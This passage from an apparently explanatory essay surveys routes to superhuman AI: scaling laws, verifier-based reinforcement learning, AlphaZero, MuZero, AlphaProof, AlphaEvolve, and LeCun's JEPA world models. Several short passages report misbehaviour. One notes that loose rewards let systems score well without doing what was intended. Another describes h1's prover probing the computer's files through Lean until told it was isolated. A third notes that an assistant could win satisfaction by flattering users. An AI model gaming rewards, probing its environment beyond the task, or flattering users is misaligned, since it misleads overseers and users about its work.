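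### Networks trained on random programs

If a network learns the mixture in its training data, then training it on the outputs of random programs should produce an approximation to Solomonoff induction. This is because, when the programs are made of random bits, each program's share of the data is its Solomonoff weight. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) were the first to try this, in *Learning Universal Predictors*. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and kept at most 256 symbols of output. They then trained several kinds of network to predict each symbol from the ones before it.

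Most random programs print nothing interesting, so Grau-Moya and colleagues changed the odds of drawing each program, which raised the yield of interesting ones by a factor of 137. They also proved that this does no harm in principle, because if the new odds are computable and every program can still be drawn, the resulting mixture is the same as Solomonoff's for some other choice of programming language. By the same reasoning, developers could favour programs that resemble human concerns and keep the guarantee.

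Larger networks predicted better, and all of them beat a rough benchmark based on the program that generated each string, although the networks were not given that program. Transformers trained in this way also did slightly better than before on new tasks, such as reversing a string. In a separate test, with a simpler source for which the exact Bayesian answer is known, the largest Transformers matched that answer almost perfectly. However, when Grau-Moya and colleagues gave them sequences of 1,024 symbols instead of 256, the Transformers failed badly, whereas the exact method works at any length. An older type of network, the LSTM, did better on the longer sequences, so performance beyond the training length depended on the network's design rather than on Bayes' rule.

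Grau-Moya and colleagues do not claim that their networks are universal. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes the ideal form of this training, in which the learner also weighs every possible distribution of programs, but like Solomonoff's own ideal, it cannot be computed. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) expresses doubt that the theory can explain why neural networks do well on new data. Networks seem to favour simple rules, but it remains to be explained which kinds of data that preference suits. The experiments seem to support the narrower claim that training on a broad mixture produces a learner suited to that mixture. Developers who rely on scaling therefore have to assume that human text is broad enough.

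### What a larger model gains

Developers use *scaling laws* to predict the log loss of a large model from experiments with small ones. The best-known formula comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained more than 400 models for their 2022 paper, including Chinchilla:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the average loss per token, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens of training text. The second term is the loss from having too small a network, and the third is the loss from having too little data. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because no reader can be certain how a sentence will continue.

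Hoffmann and colleagues' constants were $E=1.6934$, $A=406.4$, $B=410.7$, $\alpha=0.3392$ and $\beta=0.2849$. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in one of the original paper's charts and repeated the fit. They obtained $E=1.8172$, $A=482.01$, $B=2085.43$, $\alpha=0.3478$ and $\beta=0.3658$. The original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them, and Hoffmann and colleagues had also rounded $\beta$ to 0.28. The first set of constants implies that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected set implies about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla.

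With the corrected constants and 20 tokens per parameter, the formula gives these losses, in natural units of about 1.44 bits each:

| Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 | 8.0% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 | 11.9% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.955 | 14.2% |

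Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so each row takes about a hundred times as much computation as the one above it. The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.40 and the second by only 0.18. Even unlimited computation would not bring the loss below 1.817, which corresponds to a typical probability of 16.2%.

That limit is much less certain than the rest of the table. Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants give the same loss for the smallest model, 2.53, but a limit of 1.69 instead of 1.82. Two fits can match where there are data and still differ when extrapolated far beyond them, as predictions about a superintelligence require.

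The formula's shape may also be wrong. Because it adds the two terms, it implies that a given amount of extra data helps a large network exactly as much as a small one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the two interact, and that increasing both together helps more than the sum implies. They raise the sum of the two terms to a power before adding $E$:

$$L(N,D)=\left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k}+E$$

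If $k$ is 1, this is the old formula. When Videau and colleagues fitted both formulas to their own small runs and predicted much larger ones, the average error was 5.17% with the old formula and 0.70% with the new one. On another group's data, the error in the same test fell only from 2.46% to 2.31%, though the new formula did clearly better when only the model or only the data was larger. At the scale of the largest current runs, the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters differs about a hundredfold between the two formulas. Forecasts that extrapolate either formula many orders of magnitude further deserve little trust.

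### Why lower loss does not translate simply into ability

A small fall in loss can make a large difference to what a model can do, so ability may not show diminishing returns even when loss does. Suppose a problem takes fifty steps and any mistake spoils the answer. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will solve it 36% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time will solve it 78% of the time. Going from 98% to 99.5% lowers the average loss on the right step by only about 0.02 bits.

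A low average error can also hide failures on individual tasks. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, studied networks that come close to the ideal Bayesian predictor. Let $\eta$ (eta) be the network's extra log loss over a whole sequence, in bits, averaged over all tasks. They proved that the extra prediction error, averaged in the same way, is at most about $0.7\,\eta$. On a single task that makes up a share $w$ of the training data, the extra error can be as large as $\eta/w$, up to a constant factor.

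Suppose that $\eta$ is 0.01 and that one training sequence in 10,000 comes from a particular task. The ideal predictor's squared errors on such a sequence add up to at most about 9, however long it is. For the approximate network, the guaranteed limit is about 124. To prove that the problem is real, Li and Teng construct a predictor that is perfect except after an opening that almost never occurs outside one task. After that opening, it guesses at random for a long stretch, which barely affects its average loss but ruins its performance on that task. The proofs, which Li and Teng drafted with AI tools and then checked, don't establish how often this happens in practice. They do show that a model could score well on average and still be useless at something rare, and most of a superintelligence's work would presumably be rare.

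### Training against a verifier

Pretraining teaches a network to continue a text as its source would, including the mistakes. To train it to get answers right, developers use reinforcement learning with a verifier, such as a set of tests for a computer program or a checker for mathematical proofs.

The model first writes several attempts at the same problem. It chooses tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ. The verifier gives each one a reward, for example 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then compares each reward with the average for that problem. If two out of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success scores +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Finally, the program changes the parameters to make every token in a successful attempt more likely and every token in a failed one less likely, in proportion to these scores:

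$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

$x$ is the problem, $y_i$ is one of the attempts, $r_i$ is its reward and $\bar r$ is the average reward. $\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ (theta) would write that attempt, and $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction of parameter change that raises that probability fastest. Developers use many variants of this rule, and the form above leaves out their safeguards against changing the model too much at once.

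The model can learn to reason without being shown how. If attempts that check an intermediate result succeed more often than those that don't, checking becomes more common over thousands of problems. But the verifier can score only what it can test, so when the model reaches the right answer by a wrong argument, the update makes that argument more likely too. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every score is zero and the model learns nothing, so the training needs problems that the model solves only some of the time. Researchers disagree about whether this training adds new ability or mostly makes existing ability more dependable.

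### Thinking for longer and trying more often

A network performs a fixed number of steps to produce each token, so it cannot do a long calculation in one go, but it can write down intermediate results and read them back. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) gives the example of a model finding the largest solution of $x^3+5x^2-74x+120=0$. The model tries 1, then −1, then 2, which works. It divides out $(x-2)$, factors the rest into $(x+12)(x-5)$, and answers 5. Each line makes the next one easy enough to produce in a few tokens. Training against a verifier tends to lengthen such reasoning where more steps lead to more right answers.

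The other way to use test-time compute is to make many attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success and a verifier can pick out a correct one, the chance of solving the problem in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. For $p=5\%$, fourteen attempts give a 51% chance and sixty give 95%. If $p$ is one in a million, a 50% chance takes about 700,000 attempts. Without a verifier, the model must choose some other way, such as by taking the most common answer, which fails whenever a wrong answer is more common than the right one.

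Training and test-time search can partly replace each other, and Achille and Soatto worked out the trade-off in theory. With a perfect verifier, a system that has learned nothing can solve any solvable problem by trying every possible method, shortest first. If the best method takes $\ell$ bits to describe, this search takes up to $2^{\ell}$ times as long as the method itself. Each bit of relevant information from training halves that factor. For a method of 100 bits, the factor is about $10^{30}$. If training supplies 80 of the bits, it falls to about a million, which might be feasible on a large computer.

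This is probably the best theoretical case for scaling all three steps together, but it depends on a verifier, which many problems lack. Achille and Soatto also warn that with enough computing power and no penalty for time, a system could reach perfect scores by brute force and learn nothing that helps with the next problem. They would therefore measure progress by success per unit of time or computation.

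### The shortage of human text

People do not write fast enough to keep up with the growth in training runs. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computation in the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing parameters and text in equal proportion, so four times the computation calls for twice as much text. At that rate, a developer who now uses 10 trillion tokens would need about 10,000 trillion in ten years, which is roughly 77 billion books of 100,000 words each, or about nine for every person alive.

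Under the scaling formula, a shortage of text would hardly matter. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, the data term at 10 trillion tokens is only 0.037, so unlimited text could lower the loss by at most that much. But the formula is based on runs with at most 500 billion tokens. It also describes an average, and by Li and Teng's argument, a negligible average can hide large errors on rare tasks, where examples run out first.

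One reply is that developers could generate the missing data. Suppose a developer increases the task's share of the training data from one sequence in 10,000 to one in 100. If the network still comes within 0.01 bits of the new ideal, the term for imperfect training in Li and Teng's bound falls from 100 to 1. This works only if somebody can generate good examples of the task, which is hardest where people know least.

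Random programs offer an endless supply of examples, but Achille and Soatto proved that a data source that can be described in $K$ bits can speed up a universal solver by a factor of at most $2^{K}$. A solver that already tries all programs would gain nothing from the outputs of random ones. This is consistent with the results of Grau-Moya and colleagues, whose networks started out unable to run any program. The bound suggests that such data can teach a network general methods of prediction but very little about the world.

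The other reply is that a model can make its own data by acting. Genewein and colleagues suggest that developers may overcome the data shortage relatively smoothly by training on a system's own interactions, in simulation and in the real world. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues describe an experiment that gives this some support. Researchers trained an agent on a vast set of computer-generated tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, and it adapted to new tasks within a handful of attempts, about as quickly as people do.

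However, this kind of experience can provide little information. A network trained on a book gets a correction at every token, while a verifier that returns only "right" or "wrong" supplies at most one bit per attempt, even if the attempt is 10,000 tokens long. If only one attempt in twenty succeeds, the average is less than a third of a bit. A model that learned mainly in this way would need an enormous number of attempts, which it could make cheaply only where a computer can simulate the task.

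## The view that it would learn by search and from its own experience

Simulating a board game takes very little computation, and programs that learned by playing against themselves surpassed the best human players years ago. David Silver, who led the work on several of these programs at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, believe that a general system could pass human level in much the same way. It might start from human knowledge, but it would learn most of what it knew by acting, observing the results and searching for something better.

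### Why human knowledge may not be enough

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) accept that language models owe their broad abilities to human text. But they argue that in mathematics, programming and science, developers have used, or will soon have used, most of the text that could improve a strong model. They add that more text would not be enough, because it would not contain theorems and inventions that people have yet to discover. They say a system trained three hundred years ago on the best human answers would have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms. People got beyond Newton by testing hypotheses against the world, and Silver and Sutton expect that a machine would have to do the same.

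Human judgement can also hold back a system that produces its own ideas. If experts grade each proposal before anyone tries it, training cannot favour a strategy that the experts underrate. When AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game went against centuries of accepted play. A panel of professionals would probably have marked the move down, but it helped AlphaGo win the game.

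In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton uses the history of AI to argue that computing power matters more in the long run than built-in human knowledge. In the 1970s, for example, statistical speech recognition programs beat programs with hand-built knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, using far more calculation. Sutton explains that researchers design for the computing power they have, but computing gets cheaper so quickly that methods able to use more of it soon overtake the rest. He says that two methods, search and learning, seem to keep improving as they get more computing power. This history does not settle where the learner should get its data, because a language model trained on human text also turns computing power into ability by learning. The case for learning from experience depends on the later claim that human text will run out.

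Silver has since applied the lesson to the learning rule itself. In an interview reported in the newsletter article *DeepMind built an AI that invents*, he described a system that used reinforcement learning to discover its own reinforcement learning algorithm, which outperformed those people had designed.

Silver and Sutton describe a future agent with a single stream of experience that lasts for years, whereas most language models carry little over from one conversation to the next. A science agent might operate laboratory equipment, measure the results and learn from them. The agent would plan with a learned world model, and it might reason in an internal code more efficient than human language. They think today's methods are already a good enough basis for building such an agent.

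### How AlphaZero improves on its own play

AlphaZero is the best worked example of a system that learns from its own actions. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it the rules of chess, Go or shogi (Japanese chess) but no human games. Its neural network takes a board position $s$ and returns a vector of move probabilities, $\mathbf{p}$, and a value, $v$, which estimates the final result from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network starts with random parameters, so both outputs are uninformative at first.

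Before each move, the program runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. During training it runs 800 simulations per move. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the tree doesn't yet contain. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the value to the running average of every move on the path. At each branch, it follows the move $a$ that scores highest on this formula:

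$$a=\arg\max_a\left[Q(a)+P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1+N(a)}\left(c_1+\log\frac{\sum_b N(b)+c_2+1}{c_2}\right)\right]$$

$N(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the move, $Q(a)$ is the average value of the positions it led to, and $P(a)$ is the probability that the network gave it. The constants are $c_1=1.25$ and $c_2=19{,}652$, so the last bracket stays close to 1.25 until a search reaches thousands of simulations. The second half of the formula adds a bonus for moves to which the network gives a high probability but which the search has seldom tried.

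Suppose the search has run 100 simulations and has three candidate moves. Values here run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win.

| Move | Network's probability | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 70 | 0.52 | 0.106 | 0.626 |
| B | 0.30 | 25 | 0.55 | 0.145 | 0.695 |
| C | 0.10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.209 | 0.709 |

The bonus for C is 0.10 × 10/6 × 1.255, or 0.209, where 10 is the square root of the total number of visits. The search therefore tries C next. C has the lowest probability and the lowest average, but it has had only five visits, which is not much evidence. If the new position is worth 0.20, C's average drops to 0.45 and its total to 0.630, and the next simulation goes to B. If the position is worth 0.80, C's total rises to 0.730 and the next simulation goes to C again.

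After 800 simulations, the visits might stand at 160 for A, 600 for B and 40 for C. Expressed as probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, these are 20%, 75% and 5%, so the search now prefers B where the network preferred A. The program picks its move in proportion to the visits, plays the game to the end, and then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce this loss:

$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

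The first term compares the network's value $v$ with the actual result $z$. If the network valued the position at 0.10 and the player won, this term is 0.81. The second term compares the network's move probabilities with those of the search. It is 1.12 in the example and would fall to its minimum of 0.69 if the two sets of probabilities matched. The third term discourages large parameters.

Training on this loss distils the results of the 800 simulations into the network. The next time a similar position comes up, the search starts by favouring B and can use its simulations to explore what follows that move. This produces a better target for the network, and the loop repeats.

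The loop could in principle reinforce its own mistakes, but the rules always determine who won a finished game. The network can therefore learn to judge positions near the end first, and the search can use those judgements to assess earlier ones. Silver and colleagues add that the search averages over many evaluations, so individual errors tend to cancel out. Their program also added random noise to the network's probabilities for the current position, so that it sometimes explored moves the network would have neglected.

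Search also helps with the shortage of information in training against a verifier. A game provides only one result, but AlphaZero trains on the visit counts from every position in it, using each set of counts to adjust the network's probabilities for all the moves. The extra information comes from calculating with the rules, which takes more computation but no more games.

### What AlphaZero achieved

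AlphaZero learned chess by playing 44 million games against itself over nine hours. It used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. After four hours it had overtaken Stockfish, the reigning computer champion. In their first match, AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games and drew the rest (World Economic Forum, 2017).

*AlphaZero* (2018), by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports the full evaluation, including a 1,000-game match against the chess program Stockfish under tournament conditions. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew 839. Counting a draw as half a point, it scored about 57%, a clear but not enormous lead. It examined 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, so its network must have been much better at picking out the positions that mattered. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, on Chess.com, reports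 that Stockfish won many more games with White when it had a book of prepared openings, but still lost the match. AlphaZero also won 91.2% of its games against the champion shogi program Elmo. In Go, after 13 days of training, it won 61% of its games against its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero.

A person who played ten games of chess a day would need about 12,000 years to play 44 million games. AlphaZero also needed a separate network for each game, although its learning method was general. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Chess grandmasters have since studied some of AlphaZero's concepts, and researchers have found unusual ways of playing that beat superhuman Go programs.

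### MuZero and the unknown rules

AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out the position after each move, to exclude illegal moves and to recognise the end of a game. Outside games, nobody can supply such rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced them with a learned model in a program called MuZero. It consults the real game only to find out which moves are legal in the current position. The model consists of three functions:

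$$s^0=h(o_1,\dots,o_t),\qquad (r^k,s^k)=g(s^{k-1},a^k),\qquad (\mathbf{p}^k,v^k)=f(s^k)$$

The function $h$ turns the observations so far, such as the most recent frames of a video game, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Given a hidden state and a possible action, $g$ predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The function $f$ gives move probabilities and a value for any hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position. The search looks ahead by applying $g$ repeatedly.

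During training, the program takes stretches of real play and runs the model through the actions it took, five steps at a time. It then adjusts all three functions together until the predicted rewards match the observed ones, the predicted values match the later results, and the predicted move probabilities match the visit counts from the search. The hidden state doesn't have to describe the board, and it can leave out any detail that doesn't affect these predictions, such as the colour of the sky in a racing game.

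MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero at Go and matched it at chess and shogi. Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested it on 57 Atari video games, on a scale where 100% is the score of a human tester. Its median score was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for the best earlier program, which did not plan. In Go, the learned model was accurate enough to benefit from searches a hundred times longer than those in training. In Atari, the benefit stopped at about 100 simulations, presumably because the model was less accurate. The real world is much harder to model than Go or Atari games, so a system that planned this way might well soon stop benefiting from longer searches.

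These tests also support the idea that search improves the network. When Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the same network on Ms. Pac-Man without search, it learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score. After training with search, MuZero played Atari games well even when it chose moves with the network alone, so the network had learned much of what search adds. Other researchers have since found signs of look-ahead inside chess networks.

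MuZero still needed a game to play and a score to learn from. It used 20 billion frames of each Atari game, which is more than ten years of continuous play. Another version searched its old games again with its latest network, which gave it new training targets without more play. It needed only 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days, but its median score was 731%. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites work by Mandhane and colleagues, who applied MuZero outside games, to rate control in video compression.

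### AlphaProof and the proof checker

Mathematics can also provide a reliable result if the proofs are in a form that a computer can check. *Lean* is a programming language for writing such proofs. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which treats proving a theorem in Lean as a kind of game. The position is whatever remains to be proved, and a move is a step of the proof. Lean works out what is left after each step, and a finished proof counts as a win.

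According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaProof started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more. To supply it with problems, Hubert and colleagues had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Many of the translations differed from the original problem, but a mistranslated statement can still be useful for practice because the system can try to prove or disprove it.

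For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also learns during the test. It generates many variants of each problem and trains on them, according to Particle.news's summary of the paper. If the problem concerns all whole numbers, a variant might concern only even ones. Solving that variant may teach the network a technique needed for the full problem.

Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a second system, AlphaGeometry 2, had together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Their score was equivalent to a silver medal. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including the contest's hardest problem. The researchers said this took several days of computation, whereas the students had nine hours (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). They also acknowledged that AlphaProof had limitations on other kinds of difficult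 problem (Nature Asia, 2025).

Later provers have gone well beyond this. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam, a difficult contest for undergraduates. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how, in January 2026, AI solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, apparently before any human had. The language model GPT-5.2 Pro supplied an informal argument, and a system called Aristotle turned it into a Lean proof. This success is as much evidence for the view that language models will scale as for Silver and Sutton's, because the informal argument came from a model trained on human text.

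A checker matters because unchecked arguments are often wrong. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a DeepMind project in which only 6.5% of 200 graded AI solutions to Erdős problems were "meaningfully correct". But Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. The published wording of problem 728 was vague, so people had to settle on a reading before the proof could count as a solution.

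AlphaProof Nexus, the 2026 successor to AlphaProof, edits marked sections of a Lean file, and in some cases it also decides whether a conjecture is true before proving it. *h1* (2026) compares its own prover, h1, with AlphaProof Nexus on six Erdős problems. Both systems succeeded on five. On the sixth, every attempt by h1 hit Lean's time limit.

### AlphaEvolve and the program evaluator

AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches for better computer programs. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which runs any candidate and scores it. A language model reads some of the best programs so far and proposes changes. The evaluator scores the new programs, and the system keeps the good ones for later rounds.

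Genewein and colleagues mention two of AlphaEvolve's results, an improved circuit for a production chip and faster ways to multiply matrices (tables of numbers). Multiplying two 4×4 matrices the usual way takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4×4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 and also works for complex numbers. Larger matrices can be split into blocks repeatedly, and the saving grows because the method is applied at each level. For matrices with about a million rows, which take ten levels, the new method needs about 19% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

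AlphaEvolve uses only half of AlphaZero's loop. It improves the pool of programs, but the language model's parameters stay the same, so the model is no better at the next problem. Developers could complete the loop by training the model on the successful programs.

### Where a reward could come from outside games and proofs

All these systems depend on a signal of success that is easy to get and correct, but in most of life feedback is hard to get and unreliable. A shopkeeper who tried one new arrangement of her shop each day would need about 120,000 years to make as many trials as AlphaZero played games of chess. She also couldn't go back to the morning and try a different arrangement on the same customers. A version of MuZero designed to learn from less play needed a hundredth as much, though it played somewhat less well. The same reduction would still leave the shopkeeper needing about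 1,200 years.

If the signal a system learns from is only roughly correct, the system can score well without doing what was intended, and a more powerful search is more likely to find such loopholes. Even a sound checker doesn't guarantee that a system will stick to its task. While using the proof checker Lean, h1's developers noticed their model trying to explore the computer's files through it, and they had to tell the model that it was isolated so that it would stop wasting computation.

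Silver and Sutton concede that earlier reinforcement learning systems never moved from simulations with one precisely defined reward to open-ended problems in the real world. They reply that the world is full of *grounded* signals, meaning measurements of what actually happened, such as exam results, energy use, or the strength of a new material. People can provide grounded signals too. For example, someone who eats a cake can report whether it was good, while an expert who only reads the recipe has to guess.

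No single measurement captures what a person wants, so Silver and Sutton propose a second neural network that combines the measurements into one reward, depending on the user's goal. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. If the user then complains of exhaustion, the network could give more weight to sleep. They describe this as optimisation on two levels, which we can write as:

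$$\max_{\phi}\;F(\pi_\phi),\qquad \pi_\phi=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_\phi(x_t)\Big]$$

At the lower level, the agent looks for the policy $\pi_\phi$ that earns the most reward $r_\phi$, which a reward network calculates from the measurements $x_t$. At the upper level, the system adjusts the network's parameters $\phi$ to improve the user's feedback $F$. The lower level can run thousands of times for each piece of feedback, so a little human data could direct a lot of learning.

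This would make the signal easier to obtain, but its correctness would depend on the feedback. An assistant could raise a user's satisfaction by flattering him, or by recommending rest when he needs exercise. Silver and Sutton expect that users would notice many such faults and correct them over time, though they accept that there is no guarantee. Their view is supported by the fact that people can often judge a result they could not have planned, as when a patient knows that her headache has gone without understanding the drug. But some harms take years to appear, and Silver and Sutton note that drug trials take time. They expect such delays to slow AI progress.

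*Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog post, objects that Silver and Sutton never explain how the two-level process would work, and that an agent can go beyond existing human knowledge without giving up human language. Their paper reports no experiment with the combined reward, and VentureBeat called it "conceptual and forward-looking". Sutton presented the argument again in a talk that his institute, Amii, published in July 2025. Silver has left DeepMind to pursue the approach at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence, which had reportedly raised about a billion dollars by March 2026, according to *Era of Experience* (2026).

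The best evidence that grounded signals work still comes from programming and mathematics, where a computer can run the code or check the proof. Among the earlier successes that Silver and Sutton list, the closest to everyday life is the cooling of Google's data centres. DeepMind reported in 2016 that its AI had cut the cooling bill by 40%. Electricity use measures a real result, but it is a single number that a meter can read continuously, so the task is more like an Atari game than like improving somebody's health.

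## The view that today's methods lack a necessary principle

Silver and Sutton consider today's methods a good enough basis for an agent that learns from experience. Other researchers think such an agent would still lack something essential that more data and computing power would not supply. They disagree about what is missing, so one proposal could be right even if the others are wrong.

### Predicting in an abstract space

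Yann LeCun, who received the 2018 Turing Award and was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, now runs a company called AMI Labs. It has raised over a billion dollars to develop world models, according to Brown University (2026). In a lecture there, he dismissed the idea that language models will reach human-level intelligence. In The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), he said language models do well at coding and mathematics because the sequences there are predictable, but most information in the real world is not. He also argued that no robot can yet do what a ten-year-old can do without training.

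A language model can handle uncertainty about the next token by giving a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. Imagine a video of a road in which a tree's leaves fill 10,000 pixels, each equally likely to be light (1) or dark (0), and a child about to step off the kerb fills 100. If a network must predict one value per pixel and training minimises the squared error, its best forecast for every leaf pixel is 0.5. The expected error is then 0.25 per leaf pixel, or 2,500 for all the leaves, and no amount of learning will reduce it. Missing the child completely adds at most 100, so learning everything about the child would cut the total error by less than 4%. In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble quotes LeCun as saying that demanding every detail means training a system "to do something that's impossible".

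His alternative, which he proposed in 2022, is the *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. It predicts an abstract summary of the next observation instead of the observation itself. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a paper LeCun co-wrote, describe a small example made of two networks:

$$z_t=\mathrm{enc}(o_t),\qquad \hat z_{t+1}=\mathrm{pred}(z_t,a_t)$$

The encoder turns a video frame $o_t$ into a list of 192 numbers, $z_t$, called an embedding. The predictor takes this embedding and an action $a_t$ and estimates the embedding of the next frame. The training data are recordings of frames and actions, without rewards or descriptions. At each step, the training program runs the encoder on the actual next frame and adjusts both networks to bring the estimate closer to that frame's embedding. Because neither network has to generate a frame, the encoder can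 leave out details such as flickering leaves.

But the networks could also reach a perfect score by leaving out everything. If the encoder gave the same 192 numbers for every frame, the predictor would always be right. Researchers call this *collapse*, and much of the work on these systems has gone into preventing it. Maes and colleagues add a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert \hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\rVert^2+\lambda\,R(Z)$$

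$Z$ stands for the embeddings of many frames, and $R(Z)$ measures how far they are from a bell-shaped spread. The program checks this along 1,024 random directions. Identical embeddings have no spread, so $R$ penalises them. The constant $\lambda$, normally 0.1, sets the weight of the second term.

### Planning with the learned model

MuZero's hidden states could also leave out irrelevant detail, but it needed a game's score to learn which details were irrelevant. LeWorldModel needs no score. A user shows it a picture of the goal, for example a block in its target position, which the encoder turns into an embedding $z_g$. The program then looks for the sequence of $H$ actions whose predicted outcome comes closest to it:

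$$a^*_{1:H}=\arg\min_{a_{1:H}}\lVert \hat z_H-z_g\rVert^2$$

The system starts with many random action sequences and runs each one through the predictor. It keeps those that end nearest the goal, generates new sequences similar to them, and repeats. The search changes only the actions, and the networks' parameters stay fixed. The system carries out only the first few actions of the best plan and then plans again from a new frame, because errors build up over a long prediction.

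LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters, and one graphics processor can train it in a few hours. Maes and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks against two other JEPA systems. One of these, DINO-WM, uses an encoder already trained on about 124 million images. LeWorldModel did better than both at pushing a block into place and at moving a two-jointed arm. DINO-WM was slightly better at moving a cube with a robot arm, and both other systems did better on the simplest task, finding the way between two rooms. LeWorldModel finished each plan in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM.

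The embeddings also held some physical information that nobody had labelled. A linear formula could recover the block's position from them with a correlation of 0.986, and its angle with a correlation of 0.902. The prediction error rose sharply when an object suddenly jumped to another place, but the rise was not statistically significant when the object only changed colour.

A larger system, V-JEPA 2-AC, has planned simple movements for real robot arms. It takes about 16 seconds to plan each action, while a comparable method that generates pixels takes about four minutes, according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026). Sixteen seconds is still slow for a robot. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) calls the planning performance of such models "promising yet still limited".

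Maes and colleagues list short horizons among their system's limitations. If an error grew by 5% with each predicted step, it would be 1.6 times as large after ten steps and 130 times as large after a hundred. One remedy is to predict in bigger steps, so that perhaps five predictions cover a hundred small movements. *H-JEPA* (2026) proposes a hierarchy of world models, and *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) has the predictor treat a whole robot skill as a single action.

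A second limitation is that LeWorldModel makes only one prediction for each action. If the child might step either left or right, the prediction that minimises the squared error lies between the two, where the child will not be. Leaving the child out of the prediction because her movement is unpredictable would be worse. *From Generation to Simulation* mentions a version that represents several possible futures, but so far the only support for it comes from theory and toy experiments. Language models don't have this problem when predicting the next token. LeCun's argument against predicting every pixel seems sound, but the published results concern small control problems, and a system that outperforms people at research is a large extrapolation from them.

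### Intelligence as efficiency

François Chollet, the researcher who created a set of visual puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, thinks the field has been measuring the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a paper from 2019, he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. This takes account of what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks went beyond that experience. Leaving out some weights and averages, his formula is:

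$$I\;\propto\;\operatorname*{average}_{\text{tasks}}\;\frac{G}{P+E}$$

$G$ is the generalisation difficulty, the share of a task's solution that the practice examples did not contain. $P$ is the share built into the system, and $E$ is the amount of information about the solution that the system got from experience. Chollet defined all three using Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate them exactly.

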